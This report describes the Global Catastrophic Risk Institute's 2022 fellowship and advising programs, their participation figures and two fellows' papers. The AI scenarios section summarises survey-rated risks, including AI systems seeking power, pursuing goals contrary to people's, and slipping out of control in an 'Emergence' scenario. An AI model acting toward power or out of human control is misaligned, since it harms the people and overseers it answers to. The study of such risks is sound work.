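# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's 2022 Fellowship Program and Its Results

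## What was the GCRI fellowship, and how did someone become a fellow?

The GCRI Fellowship Program recognizes people each year who have worked with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small think tank in the United States. GCRI started the program in 2021 and named its second class, of four people, in late 2022. The program takes no applications. To become a fellow, a person had to work on a project with GCRI during the year. Most fellows in the first two classes had also taken part in GCRI's separate Advising and Collaboration Program, which anyone could join by sending a short email.

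### The institute

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would severely harm human civilization worldwide, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or an AI catastrophe. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded GCRI in 2011 to work on such risks, after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the leading professional society for people who study risk. GCRI describes itself as nonprofit and nonpartisan, and sees its job as connecting scholarship with decision-makers in government and industry. It operates as a project of its fiscal sponsor, the charity Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, through which it can take tax-deductible donations.

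GCRI had four staff members in 2022. Baum was Executive Director. Barrett was Director of Research and also held positions at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. McKenna Fitzgerald, who had joined in 2020 as a project manager and research assistant, had just become Deputy Director. People interested in the advising program wrote to her. Andrea Owe, an ethicist, was Research Associate. According to GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022), the institute ran on about $350,000 a year.

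GCRI had only four employees, so it did much of its research with outsiders. GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists nine publications for that year, all with several authors, many of them from other organisations. The staff had worked remotely from the start, so a student in India or Canada could join a project on much the same terms as someone in New York. This helps explain why such a small institute put effort into answering emails from strangers. The advising program served the field and also brought in co-authors.

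### The open call

GCRI has run the Advising and Collaboration Program every year since 2019. Each round begins with an open call, a public post inviting people to write in. GCRI described the 2019 round as preliminary and informal. It had some preference for people in the Americas, for logistical reasons, and had no money to offer collaborators. By 2021, GCRI had dropped the geographical preference and could pay for some project work.

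The 2022 call went out in May. GCRI welcomed inquiries about any aspect of global catastrophic risk from people in any country, at any career stage, including students, and with any academic or professional background. It especially encouraged people from underrepresented groups to write. Old colleagues could use the call to catch up, and newcomers could ask how to build a career in the field. GCRI was most interested in people whose interests overlapped with its own, and it pointed readers to its publications and its funded AI policy projects. The 2021 call had been more specific, listing nine projects that people might join, on topics including military AI, relations between China and the West, and the risk that a government might mistake an asteroid explosion for a nuclear attack.

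The email itself was a small task. GCRI asked for:

- a short description of the person's background and interests
- what the person hoped to get out of the contact
- a CV or a link to a professional website
- where the person lived and how they had heard of the program.

Ideas for contributing to GCRI's projects were welcome but optional. The call had no deadline, and GCRI expected to keep it open through the summer. GCRI wrote in its *Summary of the 2022 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2022) that there was "practically no barrier to entry", which seems fair given the terms of the call.

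Participation could then range from a brief exchange of emails to long project work. For those who wanted more, GCRI listed several options: joining a continuing discussion, working on research or outreach, co-authoring a publication, or "becoming GCRI Fellows". GCRI had created the fellowship only towards the end of the 2021 round, so the 2022 call was the first in which people could know about it when they first wrote.

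### Calls, introductions and projects

In most cases, a one-on-one video or phone call followed the email. Much of the conversation was about careers. Baum had given the same advice so often that in 2021 he wrote it up as a guide for students and early-career professionals, which GCRI encouraged new participants to read. Participants could also discuss their own particular problems on the calls. Manon Gouiran, a research intern in Switzerland who answered the 2021 call, wanted to do research but had not settled on a topic, and discussed with Baum whether to take a PhD. Gouiran's account is one of six testimonials that GCRI published from that year's participants. GCRI was promoting its program and was unlikely to publish unhappy testimonials, so they are weak evidence of how satisfied participants were in general, but they are more useful as a record of the order in which things happened.

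GCRI also privately introduced participants to each other and to people in its wider network. In a public question session in December 2021, *AMA Seth Baum Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, Baum told an undergraduate that networking is often the limiting factor for people new to a field, and that the advising program existed largely to give them an entry point. Some participants needed only advice and introductions. Courtney Tee had just finished a graduate degree and had little idea how to start a career in the field. GCRI gave Tee advice and contacts, and within a year of the first call Tee had a job at a peacemaking organisation, which Tee credited in large part to GCRI's network. Tee mentioned no joint project or fellowship in the testimonial.

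GCRI chose a smaller number of people for project work from among the participants who said they wanted to work on one of its projects and whom it judged a good fit. Aaron Martin, a doctoral student in sociology at Rutgers University and a longtime reader of GCRI's publications, wrote to GCRI in the summer of 2021. Staff talked with Martin about Martin's research and suggested work that might suit both sides. After several conversations, they agreed on a paper about how much attention policymakers pay to extreme risks, using three decades of US policy on near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets that pass close to the planet) as a case study. GCRI had already worked out many of the main ideas and invited Martin to contribute. By December, Martin was a GCRI Fellow and had presented the work with Baum at the Society for Risk Analysis (Fitzgerald, 2021, *December Newsletter*).

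Some people took a less direct path. Dakota Norris, a master's student at the University of Saskatchewan, first took part in 2019 with an interest in the business side of catastrophic risk. GCRI supplied reading lists and contacts and asked for comments on an article in progress, and Norris volunteered a few hours to format another. Norris also took part in the 2020 round. After working on Indigenous development and climate change, Norris came back with different questions and joined Gouiran and Baum on a study of moral circle expansion, the widening of the range of beings whose interests people take into account. That collaboration led to a 2021 fellowship. Allan Suresh, an undergraduate in India, was looking for an internship. GCRI had none to offer at the time, so Suresh joined the advising program, asked to work on one of the listed projects, and commented on a mostly complete paper about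 AI safety techniques.

People could also come to a project in other ways. Uliana Certan, a 2021 fellow who worked on military AI, met Fitzgerald through a mentoring program for women and non-binary people. Fellows never had to take part in the advising program. GCRI's *Summary of the 2021 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2021) counts ten of that year's twelve fellows as current or former participants, and the other two had come to GCRI some other way. Among the four 2022 fellows, GCRI's annual report identifies one participant from the 2021 round and one from the 2022 round.

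### Recognition at the end of the year

More participants than ever before went on to work with GCRI in 2021, and the institute created the fellowship to formally acknowledge their work. It later called the fellowship a "late addition" to that year's activities and said the 2022 edition would benefit from advance planning.

Each year's fellowship honours "a select group of individuals" for "exceptional contributions" to work on global catastrophic risk, made jointly with GCRI in that year. GCRI gives no other selection criteria. It describes the contributions as "exceptional" in some places and "significant" or "excellent" in others, but gives no measure for any of these terms, so selection depends on judgement. It also does not name the people who choose the fellows. GCRI had four staff members, who probably all knew the collaborators, so a formal procedure may have seemed unnecessary. But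 outsiders cannot tell how close anyone else came to being selected.

Career stage was not a criterion for becoming a fellow. The first class, as GCRI (2021) described it, ranged from undergraduates to senior professionals, came from seven countries, and had contributed to policy outreach and program development as well as research. The fellowship can hardly have served as training for those who were already established.

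GCRI mentions no stipend, curriculum or fixed term in its accounts of the fellowship. In its 2022 open call, it offered money for project work, with details available on request, so some fellows may have been paid for their work on a project, though not for being fellows.

GCRI named its fellows after they had done the work, whereas residential research fellowships usually name them beforehand. The Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington, named 21 fellows for 2021–2022 along with the projects they would pursue in residence. The Pardee Center (2022) at Boston University announced eight graduate fellows on May 3, 2022, four weeks before they began ten weeks of research.

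Some of the 2021 fellows had not finished their work when they wrote their testimonials. Certan was still in the middle of the military AI project, and Gouiran had a paper in preparation. Norris wrote of doing research "for my Fellowship", as though it were a post with duties. So the title is best read as recognition of a year's collaboration, some of which continued into the next year, rather than proof of a finished publication. Other institutions could reasonably record it as an affiliation. Lund University, for example, lists one 2022 fellowship as membership of an external research organisation, in connection with a joint paper on nuclear winter and public health.

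### Who paid for it

Gordon Irlam, who had funded GCRI's AI projects every year since 2019, paid for the 2022 advising program. Irlam and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had both funded the 2021 round. In late 2021, GCRI announced a further $200,000 from Irlam for work on AI in 2022, including support for the "talent pools" in AI and global catastrophic risk, meaning the supply of people able to work in those fields. The advising program fits that description, so this donation probably funded it, though GCRI does not say what the program cost.

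The sum was large for an institute of this size, more than half of a year's budget, although some of the AI projects it funded were still running at the end of 2022. GCRI names no separate funder for the fellowship. The fellowship paid no stipend, so its main expense was presumably the staff time spent working with the fellows, most of which GCRI would have spent on the projects anyway.

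## Who were the four 2022 fellows, and what did they produce?

According to GCRI's announcement, the 2022 fellows came from four countries and included both students and senior professionals. They worked on AI scenarios, on public health, and on nuclear war and misinformation. One fellow, the American intelligence analyst Kyle Kilian, co-wrote a study of how advanced AI might develop, which came out in November 2022. Another was very probably Andreas Vilhelmsson, a public health researcher in Sweden, who published a paper with Baum in June 2023 on nuclear winter as a public health problem.

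### Kyle Kilian and the AI scenarios

In 2022 Kilian was an intelligence officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency that analyses maps and satellite images, and led a team bringing AI into the agency's work. According to a biographical note in Homeland Security Today, Kilian had recently graduated from the US government's National Intelligence University after studying AI futures and the problem of controlling AI.

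The Foresight Institute's profile *Kyle Kilian* lists Kilian as a 2022 GCRI fellow. It does not describe the fellowship project, but GCRI gives "AGI scenario mapping" as one of that year's topics, and Kilian spent much of the year on a study that fits this description closely. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI able to perform across a wide range of intellectual tasks.)

The study began as graduate research. Kilian asked readers to fill in a survey in *AI Alternative Futures* (2022), posted on the online forum LessWrong on April 27. The post already described the framework and method in detail, three weeks before GCRI opened its 2022 call for participants. If Kilian came to GCRI through that call, most of the design was in place before the collaboration started, but GCRI does not say how each fellow joined.

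Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, published the results in November. They wanted to know how different paths of AI development might lead to different dangers, and they sorted the dangers into four groups:

- misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation
- accidents, in which a system fails in a way nobody intended
- agential risks, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with what people want
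- structural risks, which build up as AI changes the institutions around it, for example if automation made nuclear powers less confident in their own weapons systems.

Kilian and colleagues used general morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many parts that are hard to measure. The researcher lists the parts and the states each could be in, then looks at how the states combine. They divided the future of AI into 14 parts, which they called dimensions. Six concern the technology, three concern competition and risk, and five concern control. Each dimension has three or four possible states, or conditions. International governance, for instance, can be weak, moderate or strong.

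Four of the dimensions have four conditions each and ten have three, which makes 46 conditions and 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, or 15,116,544, possible futures. The authors give the same number of futures but say there are 47 conditions.

#### What the experts thought

Kilian and colleagues then asked people to rate how likely each condition was and how much it would affect society and security. They approached university groups working on AI risk, safety teams at AI companies, machine learning researchers, and analysts in defence and intelligence. They also recruited on forums and at conferences. They received 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which respondents found harder to judge.

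| Condition | Likelihood (0–100) | Impact (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries develop advanced AI first | 78 | 20 |
| System failures are the main danger | 74 | 68 |
| Several companies and countries share the lead | 66 | 56 |
| Advanced AI arrives in 20 to 40 years | 66 | 59 |
| Countries enter an AI arms race | 67 | 86 |
| AI systems seek power or influence | 65 | 84 |
| AI reaches human level, then far surpasses it within days | 45 | 88 |
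| One laboratory or government program controls the technology | 38 | 75 |

The respondents gave the highest impact score to a very rapid jump in AI abilities, but thought a more gradual change was more likely. They also doubted that a single group would control the result. Kilian and colleagues interpreted this as a move away from an older view of AI risk, in which one laboratory suddenly produces a superintelligent machine. The respondents considered power-seeking both likely and very harmful, and the researchers had not expected them to rate it so likely.

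The likelihood scores show which options respondents found more plausible. They are not probabilities, although the authors sometimes write them as percentages. Respondents gave 42 to advanced AI arriving within 20 years, 66 to it arriving in 20 to 40 years, and 43 to a later date. These options exclude one another, yet the scores add up to 151. The authors also say they were not trying to predict anything.

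The survey also had problems. Respondents with only basic knowledge of AI safety gave widely scattered answers, while more experienced ones agreed more closely. Some participants objected that the dimensions overlapped. Kilian called the survey "rather ambiguous" in a reply under *AI Alternative Futures*.

#### From ratings to four futures

To build scenarios, the authors paired conditions and averaged their scores. Human-level AI had a likelihood of 51, for example, and a competitive but fairly gradual transition had 55, so the pair received 53. Removing redundant and inconsistent pairs left 1,120. The authors used a standard clustering algorithm to sort these into four groups of pairs with similar scores, then wrote a story about the future for each group.

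| Scenario | How AI develops | When advanced AI arrives | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slowly, as countries turn inward and independent researchers look for new approaches | After about 2062 | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | Quickly but without a sudden jump, under powerful technology companies | About 2042–2062 | Structural change too fast for institutions |
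| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Through many limited systems that interact and adapt | About 2042–2062 | Systems with the wrong goals |
| Emergence | In a sudden jump, outside the West and during an arms race | Before 2042 | Power-seeking and loss of control |

The third scenario draws on researcher Eric Drexler's suggestion that advanced AI might take the form of many specialised services instead of one general agent. The paper describes the second and third scenarios as the best fit with the trends of 2022, and the fourth as somewhat unlikely but by far the most serious.

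Averaging is a weak way to judge how likely two things are to happen together. The pair in the example scored 53, higher than the 51 for human-level AI alone, but two events can never be more likely together than either is separately. The authors also chose the number of scenarios, since the algorithm produces as many groups as the user asks for. The study is therefore more useful as an organised list of possibilities, with a rough guide to which ones worried people in the field, than as evidence that the future will take one of four forms.

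Another of its results does not depend on the paired averages. Conditions with similar patterns of scores formed two large clusters. One included an arms race, weak governance, a sudden jump in abilities and an early arrival date, while the other included cooperation, strong governance and a late arrival date. This grouping is roughly what one would expect, but it suggests that respondents saw speed and poor governance as parts of the same problem.

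The paper does not credit GCRI. All three authors gave National Intelligence University as their affiliation, thanked four other people, and reported no grant. But they cited an earlier model by GCRI's Baum and Barrett of how superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe, and named it as one of the works whose spirit they followed. GCRI's year-end posts mention only the topic, so GCRI may have advised on this study or worked with Kilian on something related that came later.

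### Nuclear winter as a public health problem

Vilhelmsson holds a doctorate in public health and works at Lund University. The Climate Social Science Network's profile *Andreas Vilhelmsson* lists earlier research on drug company lobbying, the stockpiling of the flu drug Tamiflu, and Sweden's response to COVID-19, and a book in progress on climate change and health. Nuclear war was a new subject compared with this work, which had already covered stockpiling and preparedness.

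The 2022 fellowship that Lund lists alongside the nuclear winter paper is probably Vilhelmsson's, since Baum is the paper's only other author. But neither the paper nor GCRI's summary of it mentions a fellowship.

Vilhelmsson and Baum (2023) begin *Public health and nuclear winter* with the physical effects of nuclear war. Nuclear explosions over cities would start huge fires, and the smoke could rise into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out. It would then spread around the world and block sunlight for several years. Temperatures and rainfall would drop, and damage to the ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet radiation. Climate and crop models suggest that even a fairly small nuclear war could cause serious food shortages far from the fighting, and a larger one could put billions of lives at risk.

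Doctors and health organisations have studied nuclear weapons since the 1980s, but mostly the local effects of explosions. They often concluded that health services could do very little for a city after a direct hit. Vilhelmsson and Baum think preparation could make more of a difference in a nuclear winter, because many people would survive the war itself and then face years of cold and hunger. Countries that had not been attacked would still have working health systems, so they might be best placed to respond.

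The authors found that public health institutions had paid the subject little attention. The World Health Organization (WHO) had discussed the climatic effects of nuclear war in a 1987 report, but had not updated its most recent report on nuclear weapons since 1995. Nuclear winter appeared on its website only in archived documents from the 1980s.

#### The proposed research

Vilhelmsson and Baum proposed four lines of research, each of which adapts a method that public health researchers already use:

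- **Risk assessment:** Researchers could combine climate and crop models with the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates deaths and illness from hundreds of causes, to work out the total harm to health.
- **Disease forecasting:** Statistical models could help predict outbreaks. Earlier writers had suggested that plague, typhus, malaria, dysentery and cholera might spread during a nuclear winter.
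- **Attribution:** Researchers already estimate how much illness is due to global warming, and could adapt those models to abrupt cooling.
- **Geographic analysis:** Maps could combine likely targets, air circulation and farming patterns to show where people would suffer most. Island countries in the Southern Hemisphere, such as New Zealand, might do relatively well.

Most of these methods rely on records of past illness and death, and no nuclear winter has ever happened. Volcanic eruptions have caused sudden cooling, but never on this scale since modern public health systems have existed. Vilhelmsson and Baum accept that ordinary data-driven methods would not work. Any estimates would depend heavily on assumptions about the size of the war and how people would behave afterwards, which they regard as the two largest unknowns.

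#### The proposed policies

The policy proposals are more concrete. Governments could store food, water, vaccines and medicines to last until conditions improved. They could also train local health workers and emergency staff, because someone would have to distribute the supplies. The authors cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States planned emergency hospitals in rural areas that were less likely to be hit.

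They want the WHO to lead this work, write a new report on nuclear winter and update it regularly. They also suggest that public health experts could take part in debates about arms control. They are more cautious about the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which many health organisations support, because countries also have security concerns and the treaty might affect other disarmament efforts.

The paper is a short opinion article with no new data. Vilhelmsson and Baum base their case on the severity of nuclear winter and on how little public health institutions do about it, which they put at "approximately zero". That is a reasonable argument for doing some work, but it does not settle how much, since the same money could go to pandemics or climate change and they do not compare these options. Some of the preparations would also help in other disasters, which makes them easier to justify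 for a government that considers nuclear war unlikely.

### Nuclear war and misinformation

GCRI's year-end posts contain much less about the remaining work. In its summary of the advising program, GCRI lists "nuclear war and misinformation" among the fellows' subjects, but in the annual report it mentions nuclear war risk and not misinformation. The two subjects could belong to one project or two. Neither post describes a research question, method or finished product for this work.

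The subject does fit GCRI's work that year. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the institute published a series of analyses on social media about the risk of nuclear escalation and spoke to journalists about them. Baum also gave a talk on the subject in October. A fellow may have contributed to some of this, but GCRI does not say that one did.

### Why the year-end list was a poor guide

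GCRI reported nine new publications for 2022 but did not link any of them to a fellow. Three were close to the fellows' subjects: a paper on places that could serve as refuges in a pandemic, and two articles on nuclear war and the invasion of Ukraine. The only outside co-author GCRI named was the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who co-wrote a paper on the moral value of nonhuman things.

The nuclear winter paper came too late for the list. GCRI finished its annual report after December 12, 2022, the date of an event the report includes. The *Journal of Public Health Policy* accepted the paper on May 23, 2023, put it online on June 15 and printed it in its September issue. GCRI counted one chapter in a book that had not yet come out, but the nuclear winter paper was still five months from acceptance. Vilhelmsson and Baum cite a magazine article from July 2022, so they were still working on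 the text in the second half of the fellowship year, and publication the following summer was not slow.

Kilian's study is probably absent because GCRI listed its own publications, and none of the study's authors worked there. The study had appeared in November, so timing does not explain its absence.

### What Kilian and Vilhelmsson did next

Kilian left government for research on AI risk. After the fellowship year, Kilian worked on simulations and possible futures as deputy director of the Transformative Futures Institute, then led a team on societal resilience at the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. Kilian is now a senior technical analyst at RAND, a large US research organisation, and works on AI security, cybersecurity and the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities. The scenario study was close to this later work, but Kilian already had a long career in intelligence and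 a degree in data science, so the fellowship probably wasn't the main reason for the move into AI risk research.

Vilhelmsson stayed in public health. His Lund University staff page, *Andreas Vilhelmsson*, lists a research post in the same division of occupational and environmental medicine, and affiliations with a centre for medical humanities and the university's networks on epidemiology and infection.

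## How did 2022 compare with earlier years, and how did GCRI judge it?

GCRI did less in 2022 than in 2021 by almost every count it published. Fewer people answered the open call, staff spoke with a smaller share of them, and the institute named four fellows, down from twelve. But 2021 had been an unusually busy year, and most of the 2022 figures were close to those of 2019 and 2020. GCRI said that it had worked with fewer people in 2022 and that they had done excellent work.

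### The yearly figures

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Change from 2021 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to the open call | about 77 (estimate) | 60 | 96 | 73 | −24% |
| People spoken with | more than 50 | 36, plus 9 through a conference | 81 | 48 | −41% |
| One-on-one calls | 40 | 41 | 99 | 54 | −45% |
| Introductions | 27 | 13 | 44 | 22 | −50% |
| Fellows | no fellowship yet | no fellowship yet | 12 | 4 | −67% |

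GCRI counted over 173 days in 2021 (May 12 to October 31) and 152 days in 2022 (May 17 to October 15). If people had written in at a steady rate, adjusting for the shorter period would reduce the fall in responses from 24% to about 13%. But most people probably answer an open call soon after they see it, so the missing weeks in late October would have added few names. Calls per day fell by 38% and introductions per day by 43%, so the shorter period cannot explain the rest of the decline.

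GCRI spoke with 84% of the people who wrote in 2021 and 66% of those who wrote in 2022. At the 2021 rate, it would have spoken with about 62 people in 2022 instead of 48. So a little over half of the drop in conversations came from fewer inquiries, and the rest came from speaking with a smaller share of the people who wrote. Some people may have needed only an email, and others may never have arranged a call, so the smaller share may not mean that staff turned people away.

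People who spoke with GCRI received similar service in both years. They averaged 1.2 calls each in 2021 and 1.1 in 2022, and GCRI made roughly one introduction for every two people.

The 2022 respondents also lived in more than 26 countries, compared with more than 24 the year before, although most were in the United States or the United Kingdom in both years. Their interests are harder to compare. Many of the 2021 respondents named at least one of the projects listed in that year's call: 39 were interested in the AI policy project and 21 in one on China and the United States. In 2022 the largest group, 17 people, wanted to learn about global catastrophic risk in general. Another 11 were interested in AI ethics, 10 in AI policy and 5 in AI scenarios, the subject of Kilian's study.

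### Was 2021 the exception?

GCRI called the 2021 round its most successful yet. It had received 25% more inquiries than in any earlier year, spoken with more than twice as many people, and made 60% more introductions. GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019) does not give the number of inquiries for that year, but it was probably about 77, since the 96 inquiries in 2021 were 25% more than that and GCRI reported only 60 responses for 2020.

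On that estimate, the 73 responses in 2022 were just below the 2019 level and above the 2020 level. GCRI held more one-on-one calls in 2022 than in either of those years, and made 22 introductions, a number between the 2019 and 2020 figures. It spoke with 43 people in 2023, which also suggests that 2021 was the exception and that 2022 was a return to the usual level rather than a collapse.

GCRI called the first round "a bit of an experiment" and did not know how much interest to expect. Besides the 40 individual sessions in 2019, it held three group advising sessions, five group calls on particular themes and one in-person meeting. The table therefore understates how much contact people had with GCRI that year.

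The 2020 figures come from a round that ran from January to July and was open only to people interested in certain AI projects. GCRI asked everyone else to wait for a later call. The pandemic disrupted the round at first, but GCRI completed it more or less as planned. A call open to every kind of catastrophic risk in 2020 would probably have drawn more than 60 people, so the 2022 total, which came from a call on any subject, looks less impressive by comparison.

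GCRI noted in its 2022 annual report that the field had also grown. If more people were interested in catastrophic risk than in 2019, a similar number of inquiries meant the program was reaching a smaller share of its potential audience.

It remains unclear whether four fellows was a low number, because the fellowship began only in 2021. GCRI had worked with participants in earlier rounds, and in 2020 it paid small amounts to a few who had contributed substantially to its AI projects. Some of them might have become fellows had the program existed. The first class was probably larger than an earlier one would have been, since GCRI had a record number of collaborators in 2021. But GCRI gave no yearly count of collaborators, so nobody can work out how large a normal class would be.

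### Did GCRI speak with 48 people or 54?

GCRI published two different counts of the respondents its staff spoke with in 2022. Its summary of the advising program gives 48 respondents and 54 calls, while its annual report gives 54 respondents.

Someone most likely copied the number of calls into the annual report as the number of people. GCRI may have spoken with six more people after the summary's cut-off date of October 15, but the annual report does not seem to be a later count, because it gives the same totals for inquiries (73) and introductions (22) as the summary. The figure of 48 is therefore the better one to use. With 54, the fall from 2021 would be 33% instead of 41%, which would not change the overall picture.

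The 2020 figures have a similar problem. GCRI's summary of that round counts 36 people who answered the call and nine whom staff met through an online conference, which makes 45. GCRI edited the summary that October to make clear that only the 36 were respondents. But GCRI says in its 2020 annual report that it spoke with 50 people. It may have spoken with the other five later in the year, or it may have rounded the number.

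GCRI had certainly grown a lot in 2021, but the claim that it spoke with more than twice as many people that year as in any earlier year depends on the strictest way of counting. If it spoke with 50 people in 2020, then 81 in 2021 was an increase of only 62%. The claim holds if GCRI counted only respondents who had individual conversations. There were 36 of those in 2020 and probably no more than 40 in 2019, when it held 40 individual sessions.

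### How many fellows came through the open call?

| How the fellow came to GCRI | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| That year's open call | 8 | 1 |
| An earlier advising round | 2 | 1 |
| Another way, or not stated | 2 | 2 |

In 2021 the open call was the main source of fellows. Eight of the 96 people who answered it, or one in twelve, became fellows by the end of the year, compared with one in 73 in 2022.

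These figures are not reliable success rates, because one more fellow from the 2022 call would have doubled that year's figure. A single project could also bring in more than one fellow, and the study of moral circle expansion accounted for two members of the 2021 class. If GCRI started one or two fewer projects of that kind, the number of fellows could drop sharply even if the applicants were just as good.

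Some people, such as Norris, also took more than a year to become fellows, so a rate that counts only fellows named in the same year misses them. The safer conclusion is only that the open call brought in most of the first class and, as far as GCRI reported, a smaller share of the second.

### GCRI's verdict

In its summary of the 2022 program, GCRI wrote that it had "collaborated with fewer people", but that they "made excellent contributions" to the field. It pointed to the variety of their projects. The annual report says only that the advising program "went well", whereas the previous year's report called it "a great success".

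GCRI acknowledged having fewer collaborators in 2022. It also published the other totals, but did not mention that inquiries, calls and introductions had fallen too. It had opened its 2021 account of the results with percentage increases over earlier years, but it gave no percentages in 2022, so readers had to find the previous year's post to see the change.

The judgement about quality is harder to check. GCRI had used the same word for the 2021 class, so the word does not show whether the smaller class did better work, or more work per person. The institute's total output does not help much either. GCRI reported nine new publications in each year, but papers often take a year or more to appear, and most of these came from projects that began earlier.

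Still, GCRI's verdict is believable. A small staff could give four collaborators more time each than it could give twelve, and the papers on AI scenarios and nuclear winter offer some support for the verdict. But GCRI did not publish enough about the other fellows' work for anyone else to reach the same conclusion about the whole class.

### Why GCRI did not compare fellows with other participants

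GCRI did not publish a formal comparison of the fellowship and its open-call advising. Comparing them would have been difficult because, for most fellows, the two were stages of one process. On its page on getting involved, GCRI calls the advising program the primary way to start collaborating, and only collaborators could become fellows.

GCRI saw advising and research as connected even before it created the fellowship. After the first 2020 round, it wrote that advising had in practice brought in people who moved its own projects forward, even though advising and research might seem to compete for the staff's limited time.

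Better later careers among fellows than among people who had only a phone call would also prove little. GCRI chose the fellows because their work had already gone well, and many of the others never wanted to join a project. Tee's new job, for example, was a good result for the advising program even though Tee had no fellowship. A more useful comparison would be between people who found a place on a project and people who wanted one but didn't find it.

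### Counts, testimonials and surveys

Most of GCRI's evidence consists of counts of its own activity. These counts show how many people the program reached, but they reflect the staff time GCRI put in as much as the program's results. GCRI's main expense for the 2019 program was a $150 phone service subscription, so nearly everything it put into the program was staff time. When the number of calls fell by 45% in 2022, GCRI spent less time on advising, but the drop does not show that people got less out of each conversation.

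Introductions are a little closer to a result, since they can lead to jobs or joint projects, but GCRI did not report how many did. It reported that four participants from 2021 were to present research at the Society for Risk Analysis annual meeting, which none of them had attended before. That is a more concrete outcome, but GCRI gave no similar figure for 2022.

The six testimonials from 2021 give more detail about what people gained. Suresh, who had been unsure about going into AI safety, wrote in GCRI's collection that working with the institute had confirmed the decision. Gouiran became more certain about a research career and learned how to judge what conclusions the literature could support. Martin met other researchers who might become collaborators, and Tee had begun giving similar help to other young professionals. These benefits are specific and plausible, and some would not appear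 in a count of calls or papers.

But the six writers were not typical participants. At least four were fellows, while only about a tenth of the people GCRI spoke with that year became fellows. GCRI's page for new participants links to these testimonials and to one account from the 2019 round, but to none from 2022, the year in which GCRI's case depended most on quality.

Other programs in the field have surveyed all their fellows. ERA, the Existential Risk Alliance, did so after its eight-week summer fellowship in Cambridge, England, in 2023. The fellows' average satisfaction was 8.4 out of 10 with the knowledge they had gained, 7.1 with their gain in research skills, and 7.7 with the events. One fellow gave the events 9 for quality and 2 for organisation.

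The survey helped ERA find faults as well as successes. Many fellows wanted more training in the research skills their projects needed, and the most common complaint about events was that ERA did not announce them clearly. ERA had also written down its aims before the fellowship began, so it could check the results against them. For instance, it had planned to focus on networking in the later weeks, but admitted that this "didn't really occur".

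ERA's scores also have limits. They measure how satisfied people felt soon after a program, which may have little to do with what they do later, and ERA's own staff wrote the review. Many of ERA's questions would not have suited GCRI, which had no shared series of events for people to rate. GCRI could instead have asked whether a call had changed someone's plans or whether an introduction had led to anything. It had only 48 people to contact in 2022, so a short email questionnaire would have taken very little effort.

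## Why was the 2022 class smaller, and what happened to the program afterwards?

GCRI never explained why it named four fellows in 2022, down from twelve. The most likely reasons are that 2021 was an unusual year and that the 2022 open call, unlike the previous one, did not list projects to join. The war in Ukraine also took up some of the staff's time. GCRI continued the program with a shrinking team, naming three fellows each in 2023 and 2024. The last open call and the last class on record both date from 2024.

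### Possible reasons for the smaller class

With no stated cause, any explanation is an inference from what else was happening at the institute.

The 2021 and 2022 open calls differed most in the work they offered. In 2021 GCRI listed nine projects and, for several of them, described the collaborators it wanted. These included people trained in expert elicitation (methods for getting careful estimates from specialists), people from China with a view on relations with the West, and a student or early-career researcher to help study asteroid explosions and nuclear war. GCRI said it was most likely to pay for work on the listed projects. In 2022 it gave no such list, so people had to work out for themselves where they might fit in.

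This could easily have reduced the number of collaborations. Suresh, for example, had wanted an internship in 2021 and found a place by picking a project from the list. But the list does not account for the whole 2021 class, since Martin's paper on US asteroid policy was not one of the nine projects. GCRI may also have dropped the list because it had fewer new projects to offer, in which case the shortage of projects, rather than the missing list, would explain the drop in collaborations.

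Russia invaded Ukraine almost three months before GCRI opened the 2022 call. The institute had begun the year focused on research, but Baum spent part of it talking to journalists about the risk of nuclear war. In *Updates*, Baum lists 2022 media coverage that includes Australian and British radio and a Miami Herald article that 28 other newspapers carried. He had worked directly with several of the 2021 fellows, so the interviews probably left him less time for new collaborators. Still, GCRI wrote that it had spent only "some time" exploring public work while continuing its research. The war may even have created work for fellows, since nuclear war risk was one of their subjects.

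GCRI's small staff limited how many joint projects it could run, but this was also true in 2021. According to GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), the team peaked at five people in 2021–2022. It had four by December 2022, so it may have had slightly less capacity than the year before. Some of the 2021 fellows had not finished their projects by the end of that year. If staff kept working with them in 2022 without naming them as fellows again, this left less time for new fellows.

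Money is a weaker explanation. Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists major grants to GCRI totaling $457,000 for 2021 and $200,000 for 2022. But the list leaves out smaller sums, and GCRI still offered to pay for some project work in 2022. It ended the year with enough reserves to operate until early 2024, so a shortage of money probably did not force it to turn collaborators away.

No class after 2022 was larger than that year's, which is the best evidence that 2021 was the exception. The team also shrank after 2022, so the later classes do not show how many fellows a staff of four would normally take on. But the team halved between the 2022 and 2023 classes, and the number of fellows fell by only one. The drop would probably have been larger if staff numbers had been the main limit.

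### What GCRI planned at the end of 2022

GCRI ended 2022 expecting to do more public work and possibly less research. It noted that catastrophic risk had been in the news because of the war, that summer's extreme weather, and the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency company whose philanthropic arm had briefly been a major funder of the field. GCRI thought very few people in the field were explaining the subject to the public. It believed its knowledge of many risks would be useful for this work, and that it might be able to cope with the online harassment that often comes with a public profile.

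In its annual report, GCRI called this a "current sentiment" and said it had made no definitive decisions. By January 12, 2023, Baum was calling it an announced "shift toward public scholarship", meaning contributing to public and policy debates about catastrophic risk. The first two articles under this heading were about local issues, New York's housing plans and a proposed highway expansion in New Jersey, which Baum discussed in terms of climate change.

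GCRI said it would keep helping people enter the field in 2023, through new rounds of the advising and fellowship programs "or in some other format", which left the future of both programs open. It wanted funds to keep working with outside collaborators but wasn't trying to raise money for a larger team.

### Two departures

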